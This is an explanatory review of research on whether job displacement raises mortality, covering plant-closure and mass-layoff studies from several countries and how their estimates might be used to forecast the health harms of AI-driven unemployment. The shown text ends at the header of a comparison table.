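# How reliable is the link from job loss to mortality for forecasting the harms of an AI transition?

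## How does a number of lost jobs become a number of deaths?

Displacement is the loss of a job because an employer cuts staff or closes, rather than because the worker quit or was fired for misconduct. Economists and epidemiologists have studied for more than thirty years whether it shortens people's lives, and much of their best evidence concerns men who lost steady jobs between the 1970s and the early 2000s. Forecasters now use that evidence to estimate how much harm would follow if artificial intelligence (AI) took over a large share of paid work, and a few writers have forecast millions of deaths from AI unemployment. Any such figure comes from multiplying several quantities, so its reliability depends on all of them, and researchers know some much better than others.

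### The multiplication

A forecaster starts with the number of people displaced, N. The next quantity is their baseline death rate, m, which is the yearly chance of dying that the same workers would have had if they had kept their jobs. Then comes the relative increase, r, which is how much higher the death rate is after displacement, as a share of the baseline. Both m and r can change from year to year, so the forecaster works out each year separately and adds up the years, from the first to the last one in which the increase persists (year T):

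excess deaths = N × (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + m_T r_T)

Excess deaths are deaths beyond those expected at the baseline rate. Many studies report a hazard ratio, which is the death rate of displaced workers divided by the rate of comparable workers. Subtracting one from that ratio gives r. A hazard ratio of 1.5 is a 50% increase, so r, the number to multiply by, is 0.5.

Suppose 10,000 workers lose their jobs and their baseline death rate is 5 per 1,000 a year. Without any displacement, about 50 of them would die each year. Say the death rate doubles in the first year (r = 100%) and then runs 20% above baseline for five more years. The first year adds 50 deaths and each of the next five adds 10, for a total of 100. (Strictly, N shrinks a little each year as people die, but at these rates the correction is tiny.)

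Half of those deaths come from the five years in which the increase is small. If the 20% increase lasted until year 20 instead of year 6, the total would be 240. Duration therefore matters as much as the first-year increase, and it is much harder to measure because researchers have to follow workers for decades. An estimate also has to state the period it covers. Everyone dies eventually and displacement only changes when, so the excess falls to zero over a long enough period.

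The baseline death rate matters just as much. *Provisional Data* (Tsai, 2026), a summary from the US National Center for Health Statistics, gives a US death rate of 689.2 per 100,000 for 2025, a record low and 4.6% below 2024, with declines in every age group. That rate covers the whole population, including the very old, while people with jobs are on average younger and healthier. A recent economic model of AI and employment in Australia uses 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people of working age per year. With that baseline, the 100 deaths in the example become 30. Because death rates have fallen, a forecaster who takes the number of extra deaths per 1,000 workers from an old study, instead of the relative increase, also adopts its outdated baseline.

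### Cause, association and selection

The multiplication only makes sense if r is causal. An association is a difference between two groups: people who lost jobs die at a higher rate than people who did not. A causal estimate compares displaced workers with what would have happened to those same workers had they kept their jobs. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, write this as a ratio:

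relative risk = E(Y(1) | D = 1) / E(Y(0) | D = 1)

Here Y(1) is whether a worker dies if displaced, Y(0) is whether the same worker dies if not, E means the average, and D = 1 restricts that average to workers who were in fact displaced. Nobody can observe the fraction's denominator. Because of the restriction to D = 1, the result describes the kind of people who lost their jobs in that study and may not hold for workers in general.

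Job loss can appear to raise mortality when it doesn't, mainly because of selection, which means that the people who lose jobs were already less healthy than those who keep them. A hypothetical firm has 10,000 workers, of whom 1,000 have serious heart disease and a 2% yearly chance of dying, while the other 9,000 have a 0.2% chance. The firm dismisses 1,000 people, and 300 of them come from the ill group because ill workers miss more days and get less done. Even if losing a job has no effect on health, the dismissed workers will die at 7.4 per 1,000 a year and the retained ones at 3.4 per 1,000, so the death rate will be more than twice as high among the dismissed.

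Studying plant closures largely avoids the problem of poor health causing job loss, because healthy and sick workers lose their jobs together. *The Public Health Costs of Job Loss* (Kuhn, Lalive and Zweimüller, 2009) uses closures in Austria for this reason. Mass layoffs, meaning large cuts in a firm's workforce, give weaker protection because managers still choose who goes.

Even when a whole plant closes, the workers who lose their jobs may differ from other workers, because firms that fail may have had older or less healthy staff all along. To adjust for this, Browning and Heinesen use each worker's past health and employment to estimate the probability p that the worker's plant was about to close. They then give each worker in the comparison group a weight of p/(1 − p). Someone who had a 20% chance of being in a closing plant gets a weight of 0.25, and someone with a 5% chance gets about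 0.05. The weighting makes the comparison group resemble the displaced workers in recorded traits, but it can't correct for traits that are missing from the registers.

### Three kinds of study

Worker-level studies follow displaced workers and compare them with similar workers who kept their jobs. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) did this by matching the earnings records of Pennsylvanian workers to Social Security death records. Place-level studies compare death rates among all residents of areas that lost more jobs with those in areas that lost fewer. Aggregate studies relate a state's or country's unemployment rate to its overall death rate.

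Worker-level, place-level and aggregate studies suit different questions. When a plant closes, a worker-level study can show what happened to the people who worked there. It leaves out the workers' children, barbers who lose half their customers, and the patients of a clinic that closes when the town's tax revenue falls. A place-level study covers all of these people but usually doesn't show which of them had lost a job. An aggregate study also includes the effects of whatever else changes across a whole economy in a slump, including changes that save lives, such as fewer people driving.

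Only a worker-level estimate can be used for r in the formula, because a place-level estimate is averaged over all residents. Suppose 2% of a town's residents lose their jobs and their death rate doubles. If they started with the same death rate as their neighbors and nothing else changes, the town's overall death rate rises by 2%. The worker-level increase is 100% and the place-level increase is 2%, and both are correct. Applying the 100% to every resident would overstate the extra deaths fiftyfold, and applying the 2% to the displaced workers alone would understate them by the same factor. Adding a worker-level total to a place-level total would double-count displaced workers who stayed in town.

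### How writers on AI use the link

The most careful recent use of the link between job loss and mortality is *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, by Chan, Bales and two colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They reviewed studies of people without ordinary paid work, including the unemployed, retirees and lottery winners, to see what these might imply for a heavily automated economy. Their evidence on deaths is one paragraph about a Danish plant-closure study by Browning and Heinesen. The review reports that mortality was 79% higher in the year of displacement and 11% higher "even 20 years later". Because Denmark has a strong welfare state, Chan and colleagues expect larger effects where safety nets are weaker, all else equal. They infer that AI displacement could cause lasting harm to physical health, and they recommend help that starts quickly and lasts.

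The 11% is very probably a misreading. In their 2011 working paper, Browning and Heinesen estimated that displacement increased mortality by 84% in the first year, 36% over years 1 to 4, 17% over years 1 to 10 and 10% over years 1 to 20. The 10% is an average that includes the much worse early years, so the increase in year 20 must be smaller. How much smaller depends on how quickly baseline deaths rise as the workers age. If baseline deaths were the same in both decades, the increase over years 11 to 20 would be about 3%. If they doubled in the second decade, it would be about 6 or 7%. The mistake is easy to make because Browning and Heinesen themselves write that the effects remain significant after 20 years. Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that annual death rates were still 10 to 15% higher 20 years after displacement, but they studied high-seniority men in Pennsylvania.

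The fading of the effect changes little for Chan and colleagues' argument, because they don't calculate a number of deaths and a temporary rise in mortality is still a harm. But a forecast that used the 11% as a yearly rate would put deaths in the second decade roughly two to four times too high. The Danish study is also limited to men aged 20 to 60 who had full-time jobs and almost no recent unemployment, which Chan and colleagues do not mention when they summarize it.

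Their main stated limitation is that the studies come from modern, largely post-industrial societies, which future societies may not resemble. They think the findings should still carry over if displacement starts fairly soon or hits some groups and spares others, because people would then still hold today's attitudes to work. They also report that unemployment does less psychological damage where many other people are unemployed, but that the Danish increase in mortality was larger where local unemployment was high. A wave of AI displacement would presumably raise local unemployment, which on the Danish evidence would mean more deaths per displaced worker, even if the stigma of unemployment eases.

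*Artificial Intelligence, Job Loss, and the Psychiatric Significance of Work* (2026), a February commentary for clinicians in Psychiatric Times, calls involuntary job loss a "psychiatric emergency". It describes sleeplessness, rumination and acute stress that come soon after a dismissal and often turn into depression if the person stays out of work. Its only sentence on deaths says that higher mortality can last for years or even decades, particularly among mid-career and high-seniority workers. That sentence gives no magnitude, so it cannot be used to estimate r. On AI, the commentary predicts that a society which shuts many people out of productive work would have very high rates of depression and anxiety, and it cites an economic model for this prediction.

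The model comes from Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement*. The abstract opens with mental health and suicide, so readers may assume the model involves them.

*In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, a 2024 preprint by Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, models how lost jobs affect what people can afford to buy, but its equations do not convert lost jobs into deaths. The model tracks the population, the number of people who are unemployed or want more hours, the rate at which people enter that group, and the amount of capital per unit of labor. The researchers set capital per unit of labor to grow by 4, 7 or 10% a year, against a historical 1.8% in Australia. Faster growth leaves more people unemployed or wanting more hours, which lowers incomes, while higher productivity lowers some prices. At 7% a year,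 the number of people in that group is about twice as large by mid-2050 as it would otherwise have been, and income per person is 26% lower.

The equations include deaths only among people in the underused group, at a fixed 0.0015 a year, the Australian working-age rate used above. This rate is the same in every scenario and does not rise with time out of work, so r in the forecasting formula is zero by construction, and the model produces no excess deaths however much unemployment it produces. In *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health*, a companion article in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*, Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues (2025) predict "serious adverse consequences for population health" from AI displacement but do not estimate their size.

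N is also hard to get from the model. At 7% growth, it gives about 2.76 million more unemployed or underemployed Australians than the baseline. The researchers assume 1.6 underemployed people for every unemployed one, so only about 1.06 million of them have no job. Both figures count people at a single date, whereas N includes everyone displaced up to then, even those who soon found other work. The researchers present the model as a demonstration that a tipping point is plausible, using Australian data as an example.

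Researchers have measured some of the quantities in the multiplication better than others. The baseline death rate is well measured. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) used 99.9% of the 2025 death records that the National Center for Health Statistics had received and processed, so a forecaster mainly has to pick the right ages and level of health. Nobody has measured how many people AI will displace, so a forecaster has to assume a number and say so. Good measurements exist of the relative increase in mortality and how long it lasts, but only for particular workers in particular decades. Using them for AI requires a transfer assumption, that an effect found in one population and period will hold in the one being forecast.

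## Did Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs die sooner?

They very probably did. Men with long service who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania's mass layoffs of the early 1980s died at much higher rates than similar men over the next few years, and their death rate was still higher 20 years later. This result comes from *Job Displacement and Mortality*, which has the most detailed American figures for r, the relative increase in the death rate. The figures are more certain for the first years after a layoff than for later ones, which makes total deaths harder to forecast because the total depends heavily on how long the increase lasts.

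### The men in the study

Sullivan and von Wachter started from a 5% sample of workers in Pennsylvania's unemployment insurance records, which list each worker's quarterly pay from every employer in the state between 1974 and 1991. They matched these workers to a Social Security file of deaths anywhere in the United States up to 2006. The file includes 80–90% of deaths among men under 65 and more than 95% among older men. If it omits the same share of deaths among displaced men as among other men, the omissions don't change the ratio of their death rates.

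The study covers men born between 1930 and 1959 who had the same main employer (the one that paid them the most) in every year from 1974 to 1979. The firm also had to have at least 50 workers in 1979, because a percentage fall in employment means little at a tiny firm. These men had good reason to expect to keep their jobs. The study excludes women because too few held such stable jobs in the 1970s to give a usable estimate.

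Wage records do not show why a job ended, so Sullivan and von Wachter inferred the reason from changes in the firm's employment. They counted a man as displaced if he left his firm between 1980 and 1986 and its employment in the following year was at least 30% below its peak since 1974. Some of these men must have quit. Men who left firms that had not shrunk this much stayed in the comparison group, which lowers the estimate if some of them had also lost their jobs.

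The final sample had 21,573 men, of whom 7,256 were displaced. The men in the sample were in their late thirties on average in 1979. The displaced men were about half a year younger than the others, had earned about 6% less during the 1970s, and were much more likely to work in steel (29% compared with 12%).

### How much higher were the death rates?

The raw death rates, in deaths per 1,000 men per year, need no model:

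| Period | Displaced men | Other men | Ratio | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1987–93 | 5.151 | 3.670 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| 1994–99 | 8.114 | 7.053 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| 2000–06 | 11.909 | 10.270 | 1.16 | 1.64 |

The relative gap in death rates shrank from 40% to about 16%, but the number of extra deaths per year did not shrink, because the baseline death rate nearly tripled as the men aged. Over the whole 20 years, displaced men had an average of 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000 a year, or roughly 26 per 1,000 in total. A forecast that covered only the first five years would miss most of these deaths.

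To allow for the differences between the two groups, Sullivan and von Wachter fitted a logistic regression, with one observation for each man in each year that he was alive:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = δD + βx + age terms + year terms

p is the chance that a man dies in a given year if he survived the year before, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of dying. D is 1 if he had already lost his job in a mass layoff and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, x contains his average earnings from 1974 to 1979 and how much they varied. δ is the difference in the log odds of dying between a displaced man and a non-displaced man of the same age, in the same year, with the same earnings history.

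The coefficient δ is the change in the log odds of dying. For the second and third years after displacement the estimate is 0.69, which multiplies the odds by e^0.69, or 1.99, so they roughly doubled rather than rising by 69%. Because few men die at these ages, the probability of dying nearly doubled too. If 4 men in 1,000 would have died anyway, doubling the odds raises the number to 7.97, whereas a 69% increase would raise it to 6.76. Reading the coefficient as a percentage works only when it is small. The average over the whole follow-up is 0.170, which means odds 18.5% higher, close to the 17% in the article.

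Sullivan and von Wachter also let the effect vary with time since the job loss, and repeated the analysis with older men added. The percentages below are their coefficients, converted as just described.

| Years since displacement | Men born 1930–59 | Men born 1920–59 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 133% | 107% |
| 2–3 | 99% | 51% |
| 4–5 | 39% | 16% |
| 6–10 | 21% | 17% |
| 11–15 | 7% | 7% |
| 16 or more | 14% | 11% |

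The abstract gives a 50–100% increase in mortality in the year after displacement and a 10–15% increase 20 years later. The 50–100% range fits the second column better than the first. The yearly figures are rough because few men in their forties die in any one year. In 1981 there were 45 deaths in the entire sample. The dip in years 11–15 and the rise after it are well within the range of chance variation.

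Men under 45 had the largest relative increases in mortality, while men who lost their jobs after 60 had almost no long-run increase. Sullivan and von Wachter suggest this is because older men could fall back on pensions, Social Security and Medicare, the federal health insurance for people 65 and older.

From these estimates they calculated that a man displaced at 40 loses 1.0–1.5 years of life, according to the abstract. In the more detailed calculation, he can expect to live to 75.2 instead of 76.7. This assumes that the relative increase in mortality stays the same until death. The youngest men in the study were only 47 in 2006, so much of the estimated loss comes from years that nobody had yet observed.

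### Did firms lay off their sickest workers?

Selection could produce all of these numbers if managers laid off men in poor health first. Sullivan and von Wachter checked for this in several ways, some stronger than others.

One problem is mechanical. A man who dies in June disappears from the wage records in the summer, and if his firm happens to be shrinking, the definition above counts him as displaced. His death then looks like the result of a layoff that never touched him. In an earlier version of the work, Sullivan and von Wachter (2007), in *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, calculated that this error should be small and kept such deaths in the data. Their average coefficient was 0.275. For the published article they followed a referee's suggestion and dropped every man who died in the year of his firm's mass layoff, and the coefficient is 0.170. (The published version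 also follows the men for four more years, which accounts for some of the drop.)

The 2007 version has other evidence that the error mattered. Between 1980 and 1986, displaced men died at 5.5 per 1,000 a year if their firm had shrunk by 30–60%, 3.4 if it had shrunk by 60–90%, and 1.5 if it had all but closed. This is the pattern to expect if some of the "displaced" were men who had died while employed or whom managers had dismissed because they were ill, since almost everybody leaves in a closure and such men make up a smaller share. It is hard to see why losing a job in a near-closure would otherwise be so much safer. These are crude rates, though, and a man who left in 1985 must have survived until then, so they don't settle the question. After 1987 the pattern reversed, with 6.8, 6.8 and 8.1 deaths per 1,000 in the same three groups, which Sullivan and von Wachter cite as evidence against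 selection.

They also checked whether the shrinking firms had been unhealthy places to work. Firm fixed effects give each firm its own baseline death rate, so the regression compares displaced men only with men who had worked for the same firm in 1979. The increase in the death rate is 20% with fixed effects and 19% in a similar model without them, which makes unhealthy firms an unlikely explanation. Fixed effects can't rule out that managers chose to dismiss sicker men, because they compare the men who left a firm with the men it kept. The main reassurance on that point is that most firms in the sectors that dominate the sample either had a union or dismissed workers by seniority, so managers had limited freedom to pick out the sick. Adding more detail on each man's earnings and employment in the 1970s barely changed the result, although earnings are only a rough stand-in for health and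 the data include no medical records.

In the most convincing check, Sullivan and von Wachter compared all men who had worked in 1979 at a firm that later had a mass layoff, whether or not they lost their jobs, with men at stable firms. Managers' choices about whom to dismiss can't distort this comparison, because the men they dismissed and the men they kept are in the same group. Deaths among men on the payroll can't distort it either. However, most men in the group kept their jobs, which dilutes the estimated effect. A mass layoff raised a man's chance of displacement by about 30 percentage points, so dividing the group's coefficient of 0.066 by 0.3 gives the effect per displaced man. The result is 0.22, in line with the main estimate of 0.170.

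Dividing by 0.3 also enlarges the statistical error, so the 95% interval around the 0.22 estimate runs from about 0.04 to 0.40. When Sullivan and von Wachter counted only sudden drops in employment as mass layoffs, the estimate was 0.14 and the interval included zero. The estimates vary even more with time since the layoff. In the year of the layoff, the rescaled coefficient was 0.84, meaning that the odds of dying more than doubled, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that dropping the layoff-year deaths from the main analysis removed some real effects along with the false ones. The coefficients for years 1–15 and for year 16 onward are positive and about the expected size, but neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. So the check that best rules out selection supports a sharp rise in deaths at the time of the layoff, and is compatible with a lasting increase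 but doesn't establish one.

In the 2007 version, this comparison also covered the years before the layoff. Men at firms that were about to shrink already had somewhat higher death rates in the two years before (coefficients of 0.14 to 0.17, with standard errors of about 0.1). Sullivan and von Wachter's explanation is that many firms shrank gradually, so some men had lost their jobs before the official date, and earnings at those firms were falling early too. The men at these firms may also have been a little less healthy to begin with. The data can't separate these two explanations. The published table starts with the layoff year.

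The published article is inconsistent about whether men who left their firms when there was no mass layoff also had higher mortality. A footnote says they did and a later passage says they did not, though both cite the same table in the 2007 version. In that table, their death rate from 1987 to 2002 was 6.5 per 1,000, compared with 5.5 for men who stayed. Among men who had earnings in every year of the early 1980s, the rates were 5.7 and 5.5. If men who left without a mass layoff also died sooner, either leaving almost any job during that slump was harmful, as the footnote implies, or leaving a job is partly a sign of poor health.

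### What lowers the estimate, and who is missing

When Sullivan and von Wachter keep only men with Pennsylvania earnings in every year from 1980 to 1986, the increase in mortality over 1987–2006 falls from 13–15% to 7–9% and is barely distinguishable from zero. Part of the full effect must therefore come from men who stopped working for good or left the state. The smaller estimate describes men who found work again fairly quickly, because the restriction removes those whom the layoffs hurt most, so it doesn't correct the larger one. A forecaster who expects most displaced workers to be re-employed within a year might reasonably prefer the smaller estimate.

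Sullivan and von Wachter warn that Pennsylvania's recession in the early 1980s was severe and that their results may "somewhat overstate" the average effect of displacement. They still expect the direction and rough size to hold for the typical displaced worker with long service. That narrow group excludes women, workers from small firms and anyone with a short or patchy work history in the 1970s. When Sullivan and von Wachter lowered the tenure requirement from six years to three, the results were similar after adjusting for age. Researchers using European records have had mixed results. Finkelstein (2026), in *Great Recessions, Killer Trade Deals*, summarizes the finding that death rates fell in areas more exposed to the Great Recession. This does not conflict with the Pennsylvania study, because long-serving men who lose their jobs are a small fraction of the people a downturn affects.

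### Is it the lost pay?

The loss in earnings and the rise in the death rate followed similar paths after a layoff. In the first year, displaced men who stayed in work earned about 40% less than they otherwise would have, and 11 years later they still earned about 15% less. The death rate jumped at first, then remained elevated by a smaller amount.

Sullivan and von Wachter estimated how much of the lasting increase in mortality lower pay could explain. In their sample, men who had earned 10% more in the 1970s had about a 5% lower risk of dying in later years. If the same relationship held for displaced workers, their long-run earnings losses of 15–20% would raise mortality by 7.5–10%. Lost pay could therefore account for 50–75% of the total long-run increase of 10–15%. Displacement also made earnings about 16% more variable from quarter to quarter, and men with unsteady earnings died sooner,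 which adds roughly another 3%.

They then added each man's actual change in earnings to the regression. The coefficient on displacement fell to −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, so displaced men whose pay did not fall had about the same risk of death as men who never lost their jobs. A spell without work also made no measurable difference once the regression included earnings. The long-run harm thus seems to be associated more with lower-paid work afterward than with unemployment itself.

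Sullivan and von Wachter do not call the link between lost earnings and mortality causal. A layoff may cause depression, which can both reduce a man's pay and shorten his life. Frail men may also lose more pay and die earlier for reasons unrelated to money. To reduce this problem, they sorted the men into groups by characteristics such as age, industry, former employer's size and local unemployment. Some groups lost more pay because their old jobs had been unusually well paid, which has less to do with their health. Mortality rose more in groups that lost more pay, but the relationship was 40–50% weaker than it was between individuals. This suggests that something other than pay, quite possibly health, produces part of the link between individuals. The group comparison can still mislead if a layoff harms some groups' health more for other reasons. The records also don't cover health insurance,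 which many American workers lose with their jobs.

If pay does matter this much, r long after a layoff depends on how much pay the displaced workers lose, and that varies widely. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* used Swedish records to show that earnings losses differ as much within groups of the same age and schooling as between them, and that the largest losses fall on workers who were already vulnerable. A single average like 10–15% could therefore combine many people with almost no lasting increase in mortality and a smaller number with a large one.

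### The 2026 studies

Two recent American studies use designs that protect less well against selection. One appeared in the *American Journal of Public Health* in April 2026. According to Public Health Watch's *Layoffs, up 50% in U.S., linked to higher risk of early death*, people laid off once had a 23% higher risk of dying before 65 than people never laid off, and people laid off two or more times had about a 30% higher risk.

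*Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022*, a 2025 conference abstract by Yu, Kezios and colleagues, reports the same figures. They used a national survey that has followed people born between 1957 and 1964 since 1979. They counted how many of each person's jobs had ended in a layoff up to 2012, then recorded who died over the next ten years. Of the 7,234 people, 1,514 had one layoff and 537 had two or more. The hazard ratio for one layoff was 1.23, with a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.51, so the data are only just inconsistent with no effect. For two or more layoffs, the interval was 0.96 to 1.77.

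This comparison is between people who have ever been laid off and people who have not, and those groups differ long before any layoff. In the same survey, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that people who at 25 smoked daily, were obese, had less education or worked fewer than 45 weeks a year were more likely to die by 58. Several of these traits plausibly make layoffs more likely too. Yu and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, but they had no evidence, such as a shrinking firm, that a layoff had little to do with the worker.

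Their design also misses the period when the Pennsylvania effect was largest. For someone who lost a job in 1985, the study starts counting deaths only in 2012, so it excludes anyone who died in the 27 years between. The 23% is therefore mostly a measure of long-run differences, and it is higher than the 10–15% that Sullivan and von Wachter found for men 16 or more years after displacement. Selection would push the estimate upward, although the interval is wide enough to include the Pennsylvania figure. The survey includes women, and the association did not differ significantly by sex. But the overall effect is barely detectable, so only a large difference between men and women would show up.

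*Layoffs in automobile manufacturing and mortality among remaining workers* (2026) concerns people who kept their jobs. The researchers followed 9,761 people who worked at three Michigan car plants between 1950 and 1980. They counted a month as a layoff month if the share of the workforce leaving was far above a statistical forecast. Each worker's exposure was the number of such months divided by their time working at the plant. Exposure was not significantly associated with mortality among white men and women. Non-white men in the second-lowest quarter of exposure had a death rate 35% higher than those in the lowest quarter (95% interval 5% to 74%). If layoffs raised mortality, one would expect the most exposed workers to have the highest death rates, but the abstract does not report such a pattern. The researchers also tested several groups and causes of death, which makes it more likely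 that a few associations would be significant by chance.

The finding still matters for the Pennsylvania estimate, because dividing by 0.3 is only right if a mass layoff doesn't affect the men who keep their jobs. If those men also died sooner, the rescaled estimate would be too high, because it assigns their extra deaths to the men who left, and the ordinary comparison between displaced men and their former colleagues would be too low. Sullivan and von Wachter found no sign of this. If the remaining workers had been dying sooner, comparing men within the same firm should have reduced the estimate, and it didn't.

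## Do studies of displaced workers in other countries agree?

The studies agree fairly well about men who had steady jobs. In the first four years after a workplace closed, these men were more likely to die than comparable workers, by 36% in Denmark, 41% in the Netherlands and 44% in Sweden. Over 20 years the increase was 10% in Denmark and 12% in Finland, close to the long-run figure from Pennsylvania. The studies agree less about how long the increase lasts and which diseases cause it. Swedish and Finnish studies that analyzed women separately found no increase.

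### The first years after a closure

Danish registers cover the whole population and link each worker to a workplace. Browning and Heinesen used them to find 33,070 men who were working in November at a private firm that closed within the next year, for closures between 1986 and 2002. The men were aged 20 to 60, had steady full-time work, and had been at the firm for at least a year. The comparison group consists of 629,902 observations of similar men at firms that were not shrinking, weighted to resemble the displaced men. Displaced men had a 54% higher risk of dying over four years before the weighting and a 36% higher risk after it, so recorded differences between the groups accounted for about a third of the raw gap.

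Browning and Heinesen grouped men by where they worked before the closure, so a man's death the following spring could not cause him to be counted as displaced. This avoids an error that affected the Pennsylvania study.

*Job Loss, Firm-Level Heterogeneity and Mortality* (Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink, 2015) covers a narrower group of Dutch men, aged 45 to 59, who had been with the same firm for at least five years and earned at least €20,000 a year. Between 2003 and 2005, 8,394 of them lost their jobs when a firm with 5 to 399 employees closed suddenly. The comparison group was men who kept their jobs throughout the year. Displaced men were 0.60 percentage points more likely to die within five years, an increase of 34%, with a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.94 points. The estimate is the same in the 2018 journal version.

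*Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) followed Swedish workers whose plants closed in 1987 or 1988. According to a summary by Bloemen and colleagues, the chance of dying within four years rose by 44% for men aged 25 to 64 and did not rise for women.

The timing is similar too. In the first year after the job loss, the increase was 84% in Denmark and 86% in the Netherlands. (The Danish percentages are the same in the journal version, *Effect of job loss due to plant closure on mortality and hospitalization* (2012), as Bloemen and colleagues quote it.)

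Studies with similar designs can share a bias, though, and the Dutch study shows how large it might be. In the four years before the job losses, 1.05% of the workforce died at firms that were about to close, compared with 0.88% at firms that stayed open. Without controls for the firms' past death rates and other average characteristics of their workers, Bloemen and colleagues estimated a 46% increase in mortality over five years. With those controls, the estimate fell to 34%, so somewhat more than a quarter of the apparent effect came from differences between the firms. Browning and Heinesen did not control for the health of a man's coworkers in this way. If their estimate contains the same share of bias, the Danish increase over four years is about 26% instead of 36%.

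### How long the increase lasts

The Danish figure of 10% is cumulative, so it includes the bad first years. The working paper also reports the cumulative percentage of each group that had died by various dates, and subtracting one date from the next gives the increase in each period:

| Years after displacement | Increase in the death rate | Extra deaths per 10,000 men per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
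| 1 | 84% | 16.6 |
| 2–4 | 24% | 6.5 |
| 5–10 | 10% | 3.9 |
| 11–15 | 8% | 4.9 |
| 16–20 | 7% | 5.4 |

The relative increase in mortality fell throughout, but the number of extra deaths per year stopped falling after the first decade because the men's baseline death rate rose as they aged. Almost half of the 111 extra deaths per 10,000 men came after year 10. The same thing happened in Pennsylvania.

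Browning and Heinesen take the continued growth of the cumulative gap as evidence that closures did more than hasten deaths that were about to happen anyway. If closures had only killed men who would have died a few years later, the displaced group would have been left with fewer frail men, its death rate would have dropped below the other group's, and the gap would have closed.

The late figures are much less certain than the early ones. Browning and Heinesen give an interval of 5% to 16% for the cumulative 20-year increase, but much of that precision comes from the early years. Only 430 of the displaced men died in years 16–20, and a rough calculation gives an interval of about −3% to 18% for those years alone. A small increase that stays nearly constant for decades would also appear if the men at closing firms had always been slightly less healthy, for instance because more of them smoked.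 The registers record hospital stays but not smoking. Selection is therefore a more serious concern for the 7% in the last row than for the 84% in the first.

In Sweden, Eliason and Storrie found no effect after the fourth year. This looks like a disagreement with Denmark, but it may only reflect the size of the study. When the comparison group is much larger than the displaced group, the statistical error depends mostly on d, the number of deaths among displaced workers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relative increase of r, a study needs roughly

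d = (2.8 / ln(1 + r))²

Detecting a 50% increase in mortality takes about 48 deaths, and detecting a 10% increase takes about 860. Browning and Heinesen's study included 1,892 deaths after year 4, and they describe their data as much larger than those of any earlier study. A smaller study would usually miss a lasting 10% increase, so the Swedish result doesn't show that the effect ends after four years.

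### Finland's recession

Much of Finland's export industry depended on sales to the Soviet Union. When that trade collapsed, Finland's output fell by 11% and unemployment rose from 3.5% in 1990 to more than 16% in 1993. Many firms that would have survived in normal years closed, which makes selection less of a problem than usual. Three groups of researchers have studied this period.

*Causally-informative analyses of the effect of job displacement* (Zellers, Azzi and colleagues, 2025) followed 590,823 people aged 25 to 55 who had secure private-sector jobs at the start. By 2020, 93,199 of them had died. People who had lost their jobs in the recession's closures and mass layoffs had a hazard ratio for death of 1.09 (95% interval 1.07 to 1.11). The follow-up lasted up to 30 years, longer than in any of the other studies here.

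Zellers and colleagues use "causally informative" to mean that they count only job losses caused by the employer. This greatly reduces selection, as in the other closure studies, but the firms that failed may still have had less healthy workers to begin with. Zellers and colleagues adjusted for sex, age, marital status and education. In the Netherlands, adding controls for the firm's past health reduced the estimate by more than a quarter, and an increase of 9% is small enough for that kind of error to matter. The narrow interval around 1.09 reflects only chance error. ETLA's *The Long-term Effects of Finland's Recession of the 1990s on Mortality* (2025), a brief on the same results from a Finnish economic research institute, gives a higher range of 10–20%.

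Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues (2021), in *In Sickness and in Health*, used a younger group and more detailed controls. They studied workers aged 20 to 49 who had a spouse or live-in partner and lost their jobs when a plant with 10 to 1,000 employees closed between 1991 and 1993. They compared these workers with others who did not lose their jobs in those years, using controls including education, earnings, industry, region, plant size and the partner's characteristics. Displaced men were 0.14 percentage points more likely to die within five years, a 20% increase, and 0.69 points more likely to die within 20 years, a 12% increase. To check for selection, Gathmann and colleagues replaced the comparison group with workers whose plants closed some years later. The five-year estimate became larger but less precise, and the two groups had similar death rates before the first group lost their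 jobs.

Martikainen and colleagues (2007) found no effect on mortality for Finns who became unemployed when their workplaces shrank sharply or closed. They also found that unemployment was associated with a larger rise in mortality during booms than during recessions. Gathmann and colleagues think selection explains this difference, because people who lose jobs while most firms are hiring are more likely to have already had health or other problems.

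The null result is hard to reconcile with the Danish estimate for the first few years, but easier to reconcile with the Finnish one. In a group as young as Gathmann and colleagues' sample, fewer than 1% of men die within five years, so detecting a 20% increase would take about 28,000 displaced men, of whom about 240 would die. Gathmann and colleagues and Zellers and colleagues studied the same recession, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence about Finland than to two independent ones.

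### Norway and China

The main Norwegian evidence is about illness. Rege and colleagues (2009) found that workers at plants that cut many jobs were more likely to end up on disability pensions and more likely to die. *Losing Heart?* (Black, Devereux and Salvanes, 2015) compared changes in the health of full-time workers, mostly in their early forties, who did and did not lose jobs in closures and cutbacks. It found that displaced men and women both had worse cardiovascular health seven years later, mainly because more of them smoked daily. The study did not count deaths, but more smoking could cause extra deaths decades later.

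China's evidence comes from layoffs at state-owned enterprises after a change in government policy. *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality* (Song and Lim, 2020) used a health survey that ran from 1991 to 2015 and included 3,494 of these enterprises' workers. Those who lost their jobs had a mortality hazard ratio of 1.50. The ratio was 2.52 for people who lost their jobs in their thirties and 1.77 for those aged 40 to 50, though the latter was only marginally significant. Song and Lim argue that the policy, not the workers' health, caused the layoffs. But managers could still choose whom to dismiss, and if they tended to pick less healthy workers, the estimate may be too high. This is the weakest of the positive findings because it comes from a conference abstract and a small sample.

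### The results on one scale

The table gives each result as a relative increase and as extra deaths among 10,000 people who lost their jobs, which is the forecasting formula's total when N is 10,000. A dash means the source gives no baseline death rate from which to calculate extra deaths.

| Country and study | Group | Years after job loss | Relative increase | Extra deaths per 10,000 |
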